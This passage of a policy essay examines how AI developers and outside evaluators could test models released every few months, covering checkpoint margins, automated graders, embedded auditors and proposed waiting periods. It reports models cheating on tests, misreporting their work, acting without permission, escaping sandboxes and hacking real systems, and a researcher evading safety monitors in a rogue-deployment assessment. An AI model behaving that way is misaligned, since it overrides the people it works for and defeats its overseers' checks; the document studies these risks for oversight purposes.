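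A repair can also make something else worse. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). It was also less lazy (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). But it was less honest about what it had done and more often acted without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

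OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No public evidence shows that the work on laziness caused the other problems, although training a model to keep working could plausibly also make it less likely to stop and ask. Either way, testing only whether the model had become less lazy would have missed the problems that led OpenAI to cancel the release.

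Intel also checked its patches for side effects by comparing processor speed before and after the 0x12B and 0x12F updates, and found only normal variation between runs. It used a short list of benchmarks and games, while an AI developer has to look for changes in honesty, refusals, caution and dangerous abilities, among other things.

Even a simple side effect takes many runs to detect. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and a new filter raises that to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% threshold, the number of requests each version needs is:

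*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The figure 7.84 comes from the chosen threshold and chance of detection. With 500 runs in parallel, testing both versions on five-minute conversations takes about 46 minutes. Testing them on eight-hour tasks takes about three days and checks for only one kind of side effect. A developer that installs a filter within hours will therefore not yet know how it affects long tasks.

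If the fault is causing serious harm, waiting three days would be a mistake. The developer could restrict the model immediately, test the repair while access is limited and then restore access in stages.

### When the next model arrives before the explanation

Intel took about 21 months from the first user reports to reach its final explanation for the unstable processors. At OpenAI's recent average of 56 days between releases, a developer would release about 11 new models in that time. It would release nearly three in the five months between Intel's announcement of an investigation and its explanation.

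Chip makers have to keep investigating faults because customers use their computers for years. An AI developer can move customers to a new model and reassign the people studying the old one. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. In doing so, it may find out why GPT-6.1 Astra became less honest, but if the next model scores better, the company could launch it without knowing the cause.

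Outsiders may lose the chance to investigate a fault once the model is withdrawn. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its app in early 2026 and let business customers keep it in custom assistants only until 3 April, according to *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, which would let its staff reproduce an old fault. External evaluators could do the same only if Anthropic gave them access.

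Preserved weights are useful because evidence of a fault can emerge late. In August, Anthropic discovered the January 2026 incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, after it had released at least four newer models. It still had the transcripts, and with the old checkpoint as well, investigators could repeat the task to see whether the model behaved the same way.

A new model can inherit faults through reused training data, training methods or safeguards. METR caught o3 cheating in 2025 and found even more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The later model may have inherited the problem from the earlier one, or similar training may have produced the same fault twice, but customers face it again either way.

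Chip makers turn known errata into tests for later designs. Sun and colleagues note that writing such a test is fairly easy once engineers know the trigger, although the set of tests grows with every fault. OpenAI already does this with jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. AI developers could do the same for deception, cheating and unauthorised actions, and treat each fault as unresolved until a new model passes the test that exposed it. They would have to vary the test each time, because a model might learn to pass the original version without losing the fault.

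## Which tests can be done earlier, reused or continued after release?

Evaluators can run most capability tests on a checkpoint weeks before launch and keep studying the model after its release. They can also rely on an earlier model's assessment or hand part of the work to AI systems. All of this adds testing without delaying the release. But evaluators still need the final version to test the finished safeguards and to check that late training has not changed the model's behaviour.

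### Testing a checkpoint before training ends

A result from an early checkpoint can count towards the release decision if it leaves enough room for the model to improve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend such safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. For a checkpoint, the condition can be written as:

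*s* + *g* + *e* < *T*

Here *s* is the checkpoint's score on a test of a dangerous ability, *g* is the most the remaining training could add to that score, *e* is an allowance for better elicitation after release, and *T* is the score at which the developer would need stronger safeguards.

Suppose the threshold is 60 points, and the developer allows 8 points for training and 5 for elicitation. If a checkpoint scores 42, the total is 55, so evaluators do not need to repeat the slow expert tests. They only need to rerun a quick automated version on the final model and confirm that it scores no more than 50, which is the checkpoint's score plus the training allowance. If the checkpoint scores 50, the total is 63, which is above the threshold, so evaluators have to repeat the full tests on the final model.

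The developer can estimate *g* from earlier models by comparing each one's score at a similar stage of training with its score at release. If the new model's gain follows the same pattern as those of *n* earlier models, the chance that it exceeds them all is 1/(*n* + 1), or one in eight with seven earlier models. The margin should therefore be larger than the largest gain on record, especially if the training method has changed.

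A margin is also reliable only if ability grows gradually. A late round of post-training could teach a model to use a new tool, and a task it had always failed might suddenly become easy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misalignment.

Alignment results carry over least well. Nobody can predict how much the last month of training might lower a model's honesty score, and GPT-6.1 Astra became less honest as it became more capable. An early alignment test can still reveal a problem while the developer has time to correct it, but evaluators have to repeat the test at the end of training.

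Early tests can also catch harm that happens before release. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Relying on the last model's assessment

A developer can skip some tests if the new model is no more dangerous than one whose risk it has already judged acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers go without external evaluators on similar grounds. Matching benchmark scores are not enough to show that the new model is no more dangerous, because it could still be more inclined to misbehave, have weaker safeguards or get wider access to tools and sensitive systems.

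Anthropic made an argument of this kind about the automation of AI research in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and described its scope as "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", so it can cover any number of weaker models without a new analysis. But METR published its review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had given selected partners the stronger Mythos Preview, so the argument no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model.

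Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has three triggers for a new analysis:

| Trigger | What Anthropic has to publish |
|---|---|
| Three to six months have passed | A Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
| It publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model |
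| It decides that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed | An analysis within 30 days of the decision |

The policy lets Anthropic assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. It does not define "significantly more capable" with a number, although Anthropic's October 2024 version did. That version called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead used scores on quick automated tests to indicate when a model might have reached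 a threshold and need slower expert investigation.

A numerical trigger adjusts to the speed of progress, while a calendar does not. To illustrate normal progress, Anthropic's policy uses a ninefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes:

365 × ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 230 days

If the rate of progress doubled, which the policy illustrates as an 81-fold increase per year, the same trigger would be reached after about 115 days. At Anthropic's recent average of 68 days between releases, every second release would then require a full assessment, instead of every fourth. A report due every six months would allow a threefold increase between reports at the normal rate and a ninefold increase at the doubled rate.

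A written trigger is also easier for outsiders to check than a judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. They found that companies often said they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Their review predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks, but Anthropic's current wording still leaves a lot to the company's discretion.

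Small increases in capability can escape these triggers because tests are imprecise. If an old and a new model each solve 100 of 200 tasks, they look equally capable. At 95% confidence, though, the new model's true success rate could be up to 8 percentage points higher:

1.645 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.08

Over five releases, as many as 40 points could in theory go unnoticed if each model were compared only with the one before. Anthropic's policy does not rule this out, because an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so each new model can become the baseline for the next. The regular Risk Report limits the problem because it must assess the overall level of risk as well as the latest change, but at the current pace two or three releases could pass between reports.

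Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why evaluating a single model can be misleading. The threshold covers a doubling in the pace of progress that AI has plausibly helped cause. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, found that the model did not meet it, though Anthropic called this assessment uncertain. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. A developer that only checked whether each new model met the threshold might have missed the change.

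### Letting AI systems write, run and grade tests

Software has long run safety tests, and AI systems can now also write them and judge the results. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported testing three AI agents on models with planted faults. The first found the root cause of a model's hidden flaw in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. The second wrote tests for particular faults, and 88% of its tests could distinguish the faulty model from a normal one. The third held many conversations with a model to look for anything strange, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours.

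So AI agents were already good at testing for a fault someone had described, but much worse at explaining a fault that nobody had described. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic published in December 2025, also starts with a description of the behaviour to test for. It invents situations in which that behaviour might appear, runs them and grades the transcripts. Bloom distinguished nine of ten deliberately altered models from an ordinary one. On 40 transcripts that people had also graded, the best AI grader's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order.

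Anthropic set a goal of building an automated attacker that would match or exceed the collective findings of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks and have had hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, by the company's own judgment, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It compared the system with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September that targeted its biological weapons classifiers.

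That period of almost five months is longer than two of Anthropic's release cycles, so a bounty that long could not test each version before launch. An automated attacker can run again after every fix. But the comparison is Anthropic's own and covers only one kind of safeguard.

Grading remains a bottleneck even if the grader is fairly accurate. If 30,000 transcripts contain three real failures and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 300 false alarms, and around 99% of its flags will be wrong. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 50 hours to read the flagged transcripts.

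Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody reads the transcripts that contain them. To measure how many a grader misses, researchers have to know in advance where the failures are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes one way to do this, which is to give AI agents a second, hidden task alongside their normal work and have another model look for signs of it. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent.

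It is hard to find a good grader for the newest model, because any other model the developer has is probably weaker and a copy of the new model may share its blind spots. If training has taught the model that a certain kind of dishonest shortcut is acceptable, a copy may well approve that shortcut when it grades the transcript. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, which is a useful extra check but has the same weakness.

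Using another company's model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

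If a grader misses 10% of failures, adding a second, equally good grader whose mistakes are unrelated would reduce the share missed by both to 1%. But if the second grader missed 60% of the failures the first one missed, the pair would still miss 6%, and adding more graders of the same kind would lower that share very slowly. A better approach is probably to plant known failures of many kinds, find out which ones the graders miss, and have people read the transcripts in those areas.

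People are also better placed to attack the monitoring system as a whole. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitors in the spring, and another spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both found new vulnerabilities.

### Assessing companies between releases

Some questions about risk depend little on any particular launch. For example, how a company monitors its AI agents may matter more for internal deployment than the difference between two versions of a model. In late 2025, METR planned to assess the industry regularly instead of waiting for each release, and it set out to judge whether frontier developers together posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems (METR, 2025).

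The pilot covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one which confidential details could be made public, and then wrote a public report on all four.

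METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asks whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organises the evidence into means, motive and opportunity:

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used AI | They could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
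| Motive: might they try to cause harm? | Real incidents, cheating in tests and the incentives created by training | They often deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no extreme attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could they succeed? | Details of monitoring systems, tests of the models' reasoning and METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors | Monitors caught many problems, but someone could disable or fool them |

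In a test of Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI model and got past the monitors with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. An AI model has to do much of its planning in reasoning that a monitor can read, so the same attack would have been very hard for the models of that time.

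METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have made it robust against a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR considers periodic assessments like this a much more promising way to assess misalignment risks than studying one model at launch.

The companies had less control over the public report than in earlier projects because they had no right to approve it. They could still remove or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR mentioned removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without the public finding out. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore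 cannot tell from the report which company had the weakest monitoring.

Periodic reports also go out of date. METR published this one on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to its partners, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

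Developers can fill some of the gap by publishing what they find between reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is one of several standalone reports, and the company intends to publish such reports more often. It describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but evaluators could turn each case into a test for the next model without waiting for a new system card.

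### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can follow a model through training and keep evaluating it after release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

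METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research illustrates what longer access allows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or nearly 140 working days. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

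They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study. An evaluator could not have learned this from three days with one finished model.

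The public can check much less of it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of METR's embedded team, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive details. In the acceleration study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and declined to give the committee the full version.

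OpenAI's arrangements are narrower but reach further back into training. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints from the run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developer.

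Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Four months is longer than two of OpenAI's recent release cycles, and would leave enough time to understand a problem that takes three months. OpenAI might already have replaced the model by the time Apollo reported its findings, but they could still apply if the next model went through similar training.

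A more permanent system would need rules for when a finding expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, an auditor might find that a sandbox is secure as long as its software stays the same and no model scores above a certain level on a hacking test. If a new model exceeded that level, the finding would lapse, even if nobody had planned a review.

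The proposal bases the timing of audits on how quickly things change. Auditors would periodically examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to continuously monitor fast-changing parts of the product. The proposal also defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

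Current obligations are much weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if the company has significantly redacted the report and it covers a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar. METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 report anyway, but its reviews appeared on 20 October and 5 November, after Mythos 5.1 came out and shortly before Mythos 5.2.

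### A schedule for a model replaced every 90 days

The following schedule is hypothetical. It starts the day after one release and ends with the next release on day 90. Outside evaluators receive their first checkpoint on day 43, 47 days before launch, which matches the lead time of METR's observations on Mythos 5.2.

| Days | Work | What evaluators test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90 and after launch | Monitoring real use, automated attacks on classifiers, repeated checks of access controls, work by embedded evaluators | Every version in use |
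| 1–42 | Agreeing access, connecting tools, writing harder tasks, running a six-week trial with human participants | The previous model |
| 43–70 | Full capability tests with several rounds of elicitation, first alignment tests | A checkpoint |
| 71–84 | Comparison with the checkpoint's results, repeated alignment tests, attacks on the safeguards | The final version |
| 85–90 | Developer's response, written report and release decision | Nothing new, unless an earlier result needs checking |

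The checkpoint tests last 20 business days, the length suggested in the published standards. Most of the sequential work counted in the earlier time formula takes place before day 71. The human trial tests the previous model, so it can be a baseline for judging how much help the new model might give, but it cannot show that the new model is safe.

Evaluators can still run a fairly large set of long tasks in the last 14 days of testing. With 500 eight-hour runs in parallel, they could complete 21,000 runs (14 days × 3 runs per day × 500). If they found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 7,000, assuming that the runs were independent and the graders missed nothing.

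An evaluator would spend 42 days of each 90-day cycle on each model. Working with three developers would take 126 team-days per cycle, so the evaluator would need at least two teams, or three if the launches fell close together. Chip makers staffed their overlapping projects similarly.

The schedule leaves almost no time for late fixes. If attackers found a universal jailbreak on day 80 and the developer fixed it on day 83, evaluators would have two days to test the new safeguards before the report was due. The developer could postpone the launch, or release the model first to a small group of trusted users while testing continued. Ideally, it would decide before day 71 which changes restart the 14 days, much as Intel set its tape-out criteria early.

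## Would a compulsory waiting period make testing deeper?

A compulsory wait gives testers more time only if it blocks something the developer would otherwise do immediately. Most of the proposals from late 2026 would delay the use of a new model in AI research. A developer could comply with some of them and still release the model to the public on the day it finished training.

### What should have to wait?

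A compulsory waiting period could apply to public release, internal deployment or the use of a model to build its successor. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a check at public release comes too late. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm the public before it has any customers. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue its own goals while working inside the company.

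METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers, but as long as the weights exist, someone could steal them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and at the very least to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before public release necessary.

Events in the summer of 2026 supported METR's argument. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. Better sandboxes would have helped more than a waiting period. A wait before public release or internal deployment would not have prevented an escape during testing,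 because either rule would have to let testers run the model.

| What the rule blocks | Harm it could prevent | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by staff, damage inside the company |
| Internal deployment | Misuse by staff, damage by agents doing the company's work | Theft, escapes during testing |
| Building a successor | A faulty model tampering with the next one | Misuse by customers or staff, damage during other internal work |

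Internal deployment seems the best place for the main gate, provided that the rule also covers public release. Developers want to use a new model internally as soon as possible, so a gate there would require testing early, when it could still prevent most of the harm. Internal use is also growing. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, cites an estimate from a leaked investor letter that Anthropic's own use had risen to about a third of all Claude use, from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

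### What Amodei proposed

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for federal legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development but argues that the industry must slow down enough to develop AI safely.

The proposal is best known for a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend substantially. During the wait, a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He compares the wait to a control rod that slows a nuclear reaction.

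This wait would not necessarily lengthen testing before release because, as worded, it restricts only AI research. A developer could still sell the model from the first day. The wait might even encourage a faster launch, because serving customers would be one of the few profitable uses left for an expensive new model.

Other parts of the proposal, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), deal with testing directly. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing". The government could block a public release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

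Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power to block but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, because risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers that power to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

Testing could become much deeper if a law combined the two ideas and reserved the whole wait for testers. Sixty days contain about 43 weekdays, more than twice the 20 business days in the published standards. An evaluator who revised the prompts and tools once every working day could fit in about 40 rounds of elicitation. With 500 eight-hour tasks running in parallel, the evaluator could also complete:

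60 days × 3 runs per day × 500 = 90,000 runs

If none of those runs failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 30,000, under the same assumptions as before. Ninety days would lower it to 1 in 45,000. The extra 30 days lower the bound by only a third, so after the first two months, more varied tasks would probably help more than additional runs.

### What Anthropic has delayed

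Anthropic announced several delays of its own in the same essay, and some press reports confused them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay in training, although its headline refers to a release. CyberScoop also treats the six-week training delay as a delay to public release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes between the delays.

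| Step | What Anthropic is holding back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a model that advances the frontier in research to improve future models | 14 days after training |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation | January 2027 at the earliest, at least six weeks late |

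Amodei also said that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The 14-day wait is an experiment that Anthropic may extend. It includes ten weekdays, half the period in the published standards. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic would be waiting alone, but a law would make its American rivals wait too.

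The release pause probably helps testers of safeguards most. Because it has no fixed end date, Anthropic could fix a serious jailbreak found late without missing a deadline. But Anthropic itself decides when the classifiers are good enough, so outsiders would need to see the standard it uses to judge that decision.

The training delay does not give evaluators more time with a finished model, because the model does not exist yet. They could use the six weeks to write harder tasks and try them on current models. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It says that no incident caused the delay and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A staffing change may matter more for evaluation than the six weeks. Constantin reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff, including several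 senior leaders from its capability teams, to safety and security work.

### Starting the clock with an auditor

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule for internal use. Before using a checkpoint, a developer would file its hash with an auditor. A hash is a digital fingerprint of the weights, and nobody could reconstruct the model from it.

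The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. Examples include faults that appear only in long tasks, in large groups of agents or in models with memory. The developer could continue training during the wait, because annawang decided that blocking it might lead developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

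A compulsory wait would be less of a burden than it sounds, because the developer could keep training during it. Suppose a developer submits a new checkpoint for testing every five days. With a ten-day wait, it would have two checkpoints in testing at any time, and its staff would always use a model at least ten days old. With a 90-day wait, it would have 18 in testing. Chip companies similarly kept several projects under way at once. Testing 18 checkpoints thoroughly would require far more people, so evaluators would probably study a few in depth and compare the others with them.

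Ten days is also too short for outside evaluators to do much testing. The period includes six to eight weekdays, and an evaluator may need several of them to connect tools and write a report. The rule would have more effect if the ten days began only once outside evaluators had working access.

### Starting the clock at public release

Patel proposes requiring companies to make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Patel argues that if a company does not trust its safeguards enough to sell a model, it should not trust that model to develop a more powerful one. Patel compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park, then leaving it at home with a baby.

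Public release would expose the model to far more people than any evaluator could hire. It would also keep companies from hiding their strongest systems, which Patel expects to happen more as research becomes more valuable than sales. OpenAI's releases have recently averaged 56 days apart, so a 90-day period would be longer than a full release cycle, and the company would always have to build new models with the help of older ones.

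The rule would give a company eager to use its model in research a new reason to launch early, because every extra day of private testing before release would postpone the start of the 90 days. Patel says developers should still take the time to prepare safeguards, but the rule would need a separate minimum for private testing to make sure they did.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the proposal convincing overall but doubts that 90 uneventful days of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successors. Customers mostly cannot give the model access to the company's training data, its internal tools or the sandbox for the next model, which are the things it could tamper with during research.

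The public and internal versions may also differ. In Patel's own example, Anthropic could use Mythos in research only if Fable was also available to the public. Because Fable has stricter safeguards, its public use would not fully test how Mythos behaves without them.

Patel also claims that before using a model for research, a company has to solve all the problems it would have to solve to make the model safe for the public, and others too. That seems right for deception and poor monitoring. It is less convincing for misuse, because a company can choose which staff use a model more carefully than it can choose its customers. A model could be too dangerous to sell but still reasonably safe for 20 vetted researchers to use.

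### How much would a wait slow AI development?

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how long Amodei's proposal would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Their estimates were 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones.

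| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
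| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. It is small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is on hold.

Gould and Bostock give a similar reason for their result. During a wait, researchers continue to work with the best model available, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose each model makes research 20% faster than the one before, and a developer would normally need 60 days of research for the next model. If a wait forces it to use the previous model throughout, the same research takes 60 × 1.2 = 72 days, which gives evaluators 12 more days between releases. If each model doubled the speed of research, the cycle would grow to 120 days. So a fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow, but a much larger one when AI is greatly speeding up research.

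The published estimates depend on several assumptions. Lifland assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would have less effect. The takeoff model also fixes the growth of computing power in advance, so in the simulation faster AI progress does not attract more investment.

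The starting point is uncertain too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, based largely on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a related model with one assumption changed: AI systems would get better at experiments with measurable results as quickly as before, but would improve only a sixth as fast at judging whether those results mattered in the real world. This moved the date when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything from June 2027 to February 2029. That one assumption can shift the date by 20 months suggests that 126 days is not a precise forecast.

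Other measures might slow development more. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. The company in their example uses 64%. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Amodei, according to CyberScoop, is open to caps but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for improving their safeguards.

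A cap would help evaluators by spacing out releases, but it would not reserve any time for testing. A company could train one model a year and still give outsiders only three days with it. A 20-day wait with guaranteed access would therefore deepen testing more than a cap would, even though the cap might delay superintelligence for longer.

### Would anyone use the time to test?

A developer could satisfy a simple waiting rule by leaving a model unused for 60 days. To make testing deeper, a law would also have to specify some of the work, such as which abilities to test, how many runs evaluators can make per day and what access they receive. Evaluators based inside the company could confirm that the tests took place.

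A company in a hurry can finish a list of required tests quickly by choosing easy ones, but it cannot shorten a compulsory 60-day waiting period. The safest rule would therefore include both a minimum period and a condition for release. A model that failed the condition on day 60 would remain unreleased.

Developers would also be tempted to label a major new model a minor update. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is open to dispute, as is similar wording in Anthropic's own policy. annawang proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, and penalising developers that wrongly claim an exemption. A minor update that skipped the wait would never become the baseline, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a wait. Measurement error could still hide some of those improvements.

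A company could use an unapproved model in secret. The auditor would have the hashes the company filed but would not know about any checkpoint it left out. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research, including a delay to internal deployment, requires audited records of what a company's computers are doing. Otherwise, the company could do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors. Whistleblowers and resident evaluators might notice, but an audit of computing power would cover more of the company.

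### What if the model changes during the wait?

A hash would show any change to the weights, but not whether the change mattered. The hash would change whether the developer had repaired a few weights or trained the model for another month.

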